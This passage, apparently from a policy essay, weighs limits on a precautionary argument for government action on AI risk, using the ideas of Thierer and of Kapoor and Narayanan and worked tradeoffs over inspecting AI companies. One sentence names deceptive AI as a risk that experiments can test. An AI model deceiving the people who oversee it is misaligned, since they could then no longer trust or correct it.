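### Limits that would keep the argument from spreading

Without limits, the argument would support a ban on printing as well as action on AI. Four limits could help: the danger should have a credible mechanism, the measure should reduce that danger, people should be able to reverse the measure, and the measure's own dangers should count. Critics could accuse supporters of adding these only to avoid embarrassing conclusions, so it matters whether the limits follow from the argument's own premises.

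The argument implies that the danger of the remedy must be counted, because premise 1 also condemns measures that would permanently stop people from correcting mistakes. It supports only measures that actually lower the risk, so a government has to explain how its rule would make extinction less likely, not just how terrible extinction would be.

Reversibility is a good guide but shouldn't be an absolute rule. The calculation already includes the chance of permanent control and the length of the restriction, which are most of what makes irreversible measures bad. It would be absurd to reject a ban on one type of engineered virus just because it's permanent, if it would prevent a 10% chance of extinction and leave people free to do everything else. Reversible measures also take preparation. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative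 AI, so they have to start before it exists.

The demand for a credible mechanism is the hardest to justify. A danger that nobody has thought of could still be fatal, and Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might go extinct includes "something unforeseen". But without a mechanism, people can't tell whether a measure makes the danger smaller or larger. Banning a technology might prevent an unknown disaster or remove the only defence against it, and nobody has reason to think either outcome more likely. Once somebody describes how the disaster would happen, people can look for ways to interrupt it. They can still build general defences against unknown dangers, such as food stores and well-run hospitals.

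That reason is based on what people can know, so the exception is not arbitrary, but it leaves open how credible a mechanism has to be. The bishops of 1515 had a mechanism they found entirely convincing. Dynamists could reasonably require one that critics can test, at least in part, and that governments will stop relying on if it fails. Claims about deceptive AI meet this condition better than claims about damnation, because researchers can run experiments and publish results that count against either side.

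Adam Thierer, who recommended Postrel's book to Toner, has proposed his own exception. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission. He would reserve precautionary restrictions for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. "Irreversible" and "catastrophic" fit the dynamist argument well, since they describe errors that nobody can learn from.

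The other conditions are harder to defend if a harm has to meet all of them. In the first row of the table, a 10% risk was enough to justify a measure that removed 2% of openness, though few people would call a 10% risk highly probable. Requiring a harm to be "immediate" is reasonable when waiting keeps every option open, but the last chance to prevent a lock-in might come years before anyone suffers from it. Thierer's wording would also exclude most existential risks, and waiting until such a risk is both probable and immediate may leave too little time to prevent it.

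Kapoor and Narayanan offer a more flexible test in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They want stronger reasons for a measure the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They also worry that AI will not be the last powerful technology with both good and bad uses, and that what governments control could expand permanently if each new one brings new emergency powers. In the calculation, *c* should therefore include the effect of the precedent a rule sets as well as the effect of the rule itself.

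These limits can lead to conclusions that either side would dislike, so they were not invented only to avoid unwelcome conclusions. If the risk of closure is 10%, and inspections of AI companies would cut it by 5 percentage points while the inspectors' powers added 1 point, dynamists should accept the inspections even if they reduced openness by about 4%, a considerable loss that many would hate. If the inspectors' powers added 5 points instead, people who fear extinction should reject the inspections, even though they would make extinction less likely.
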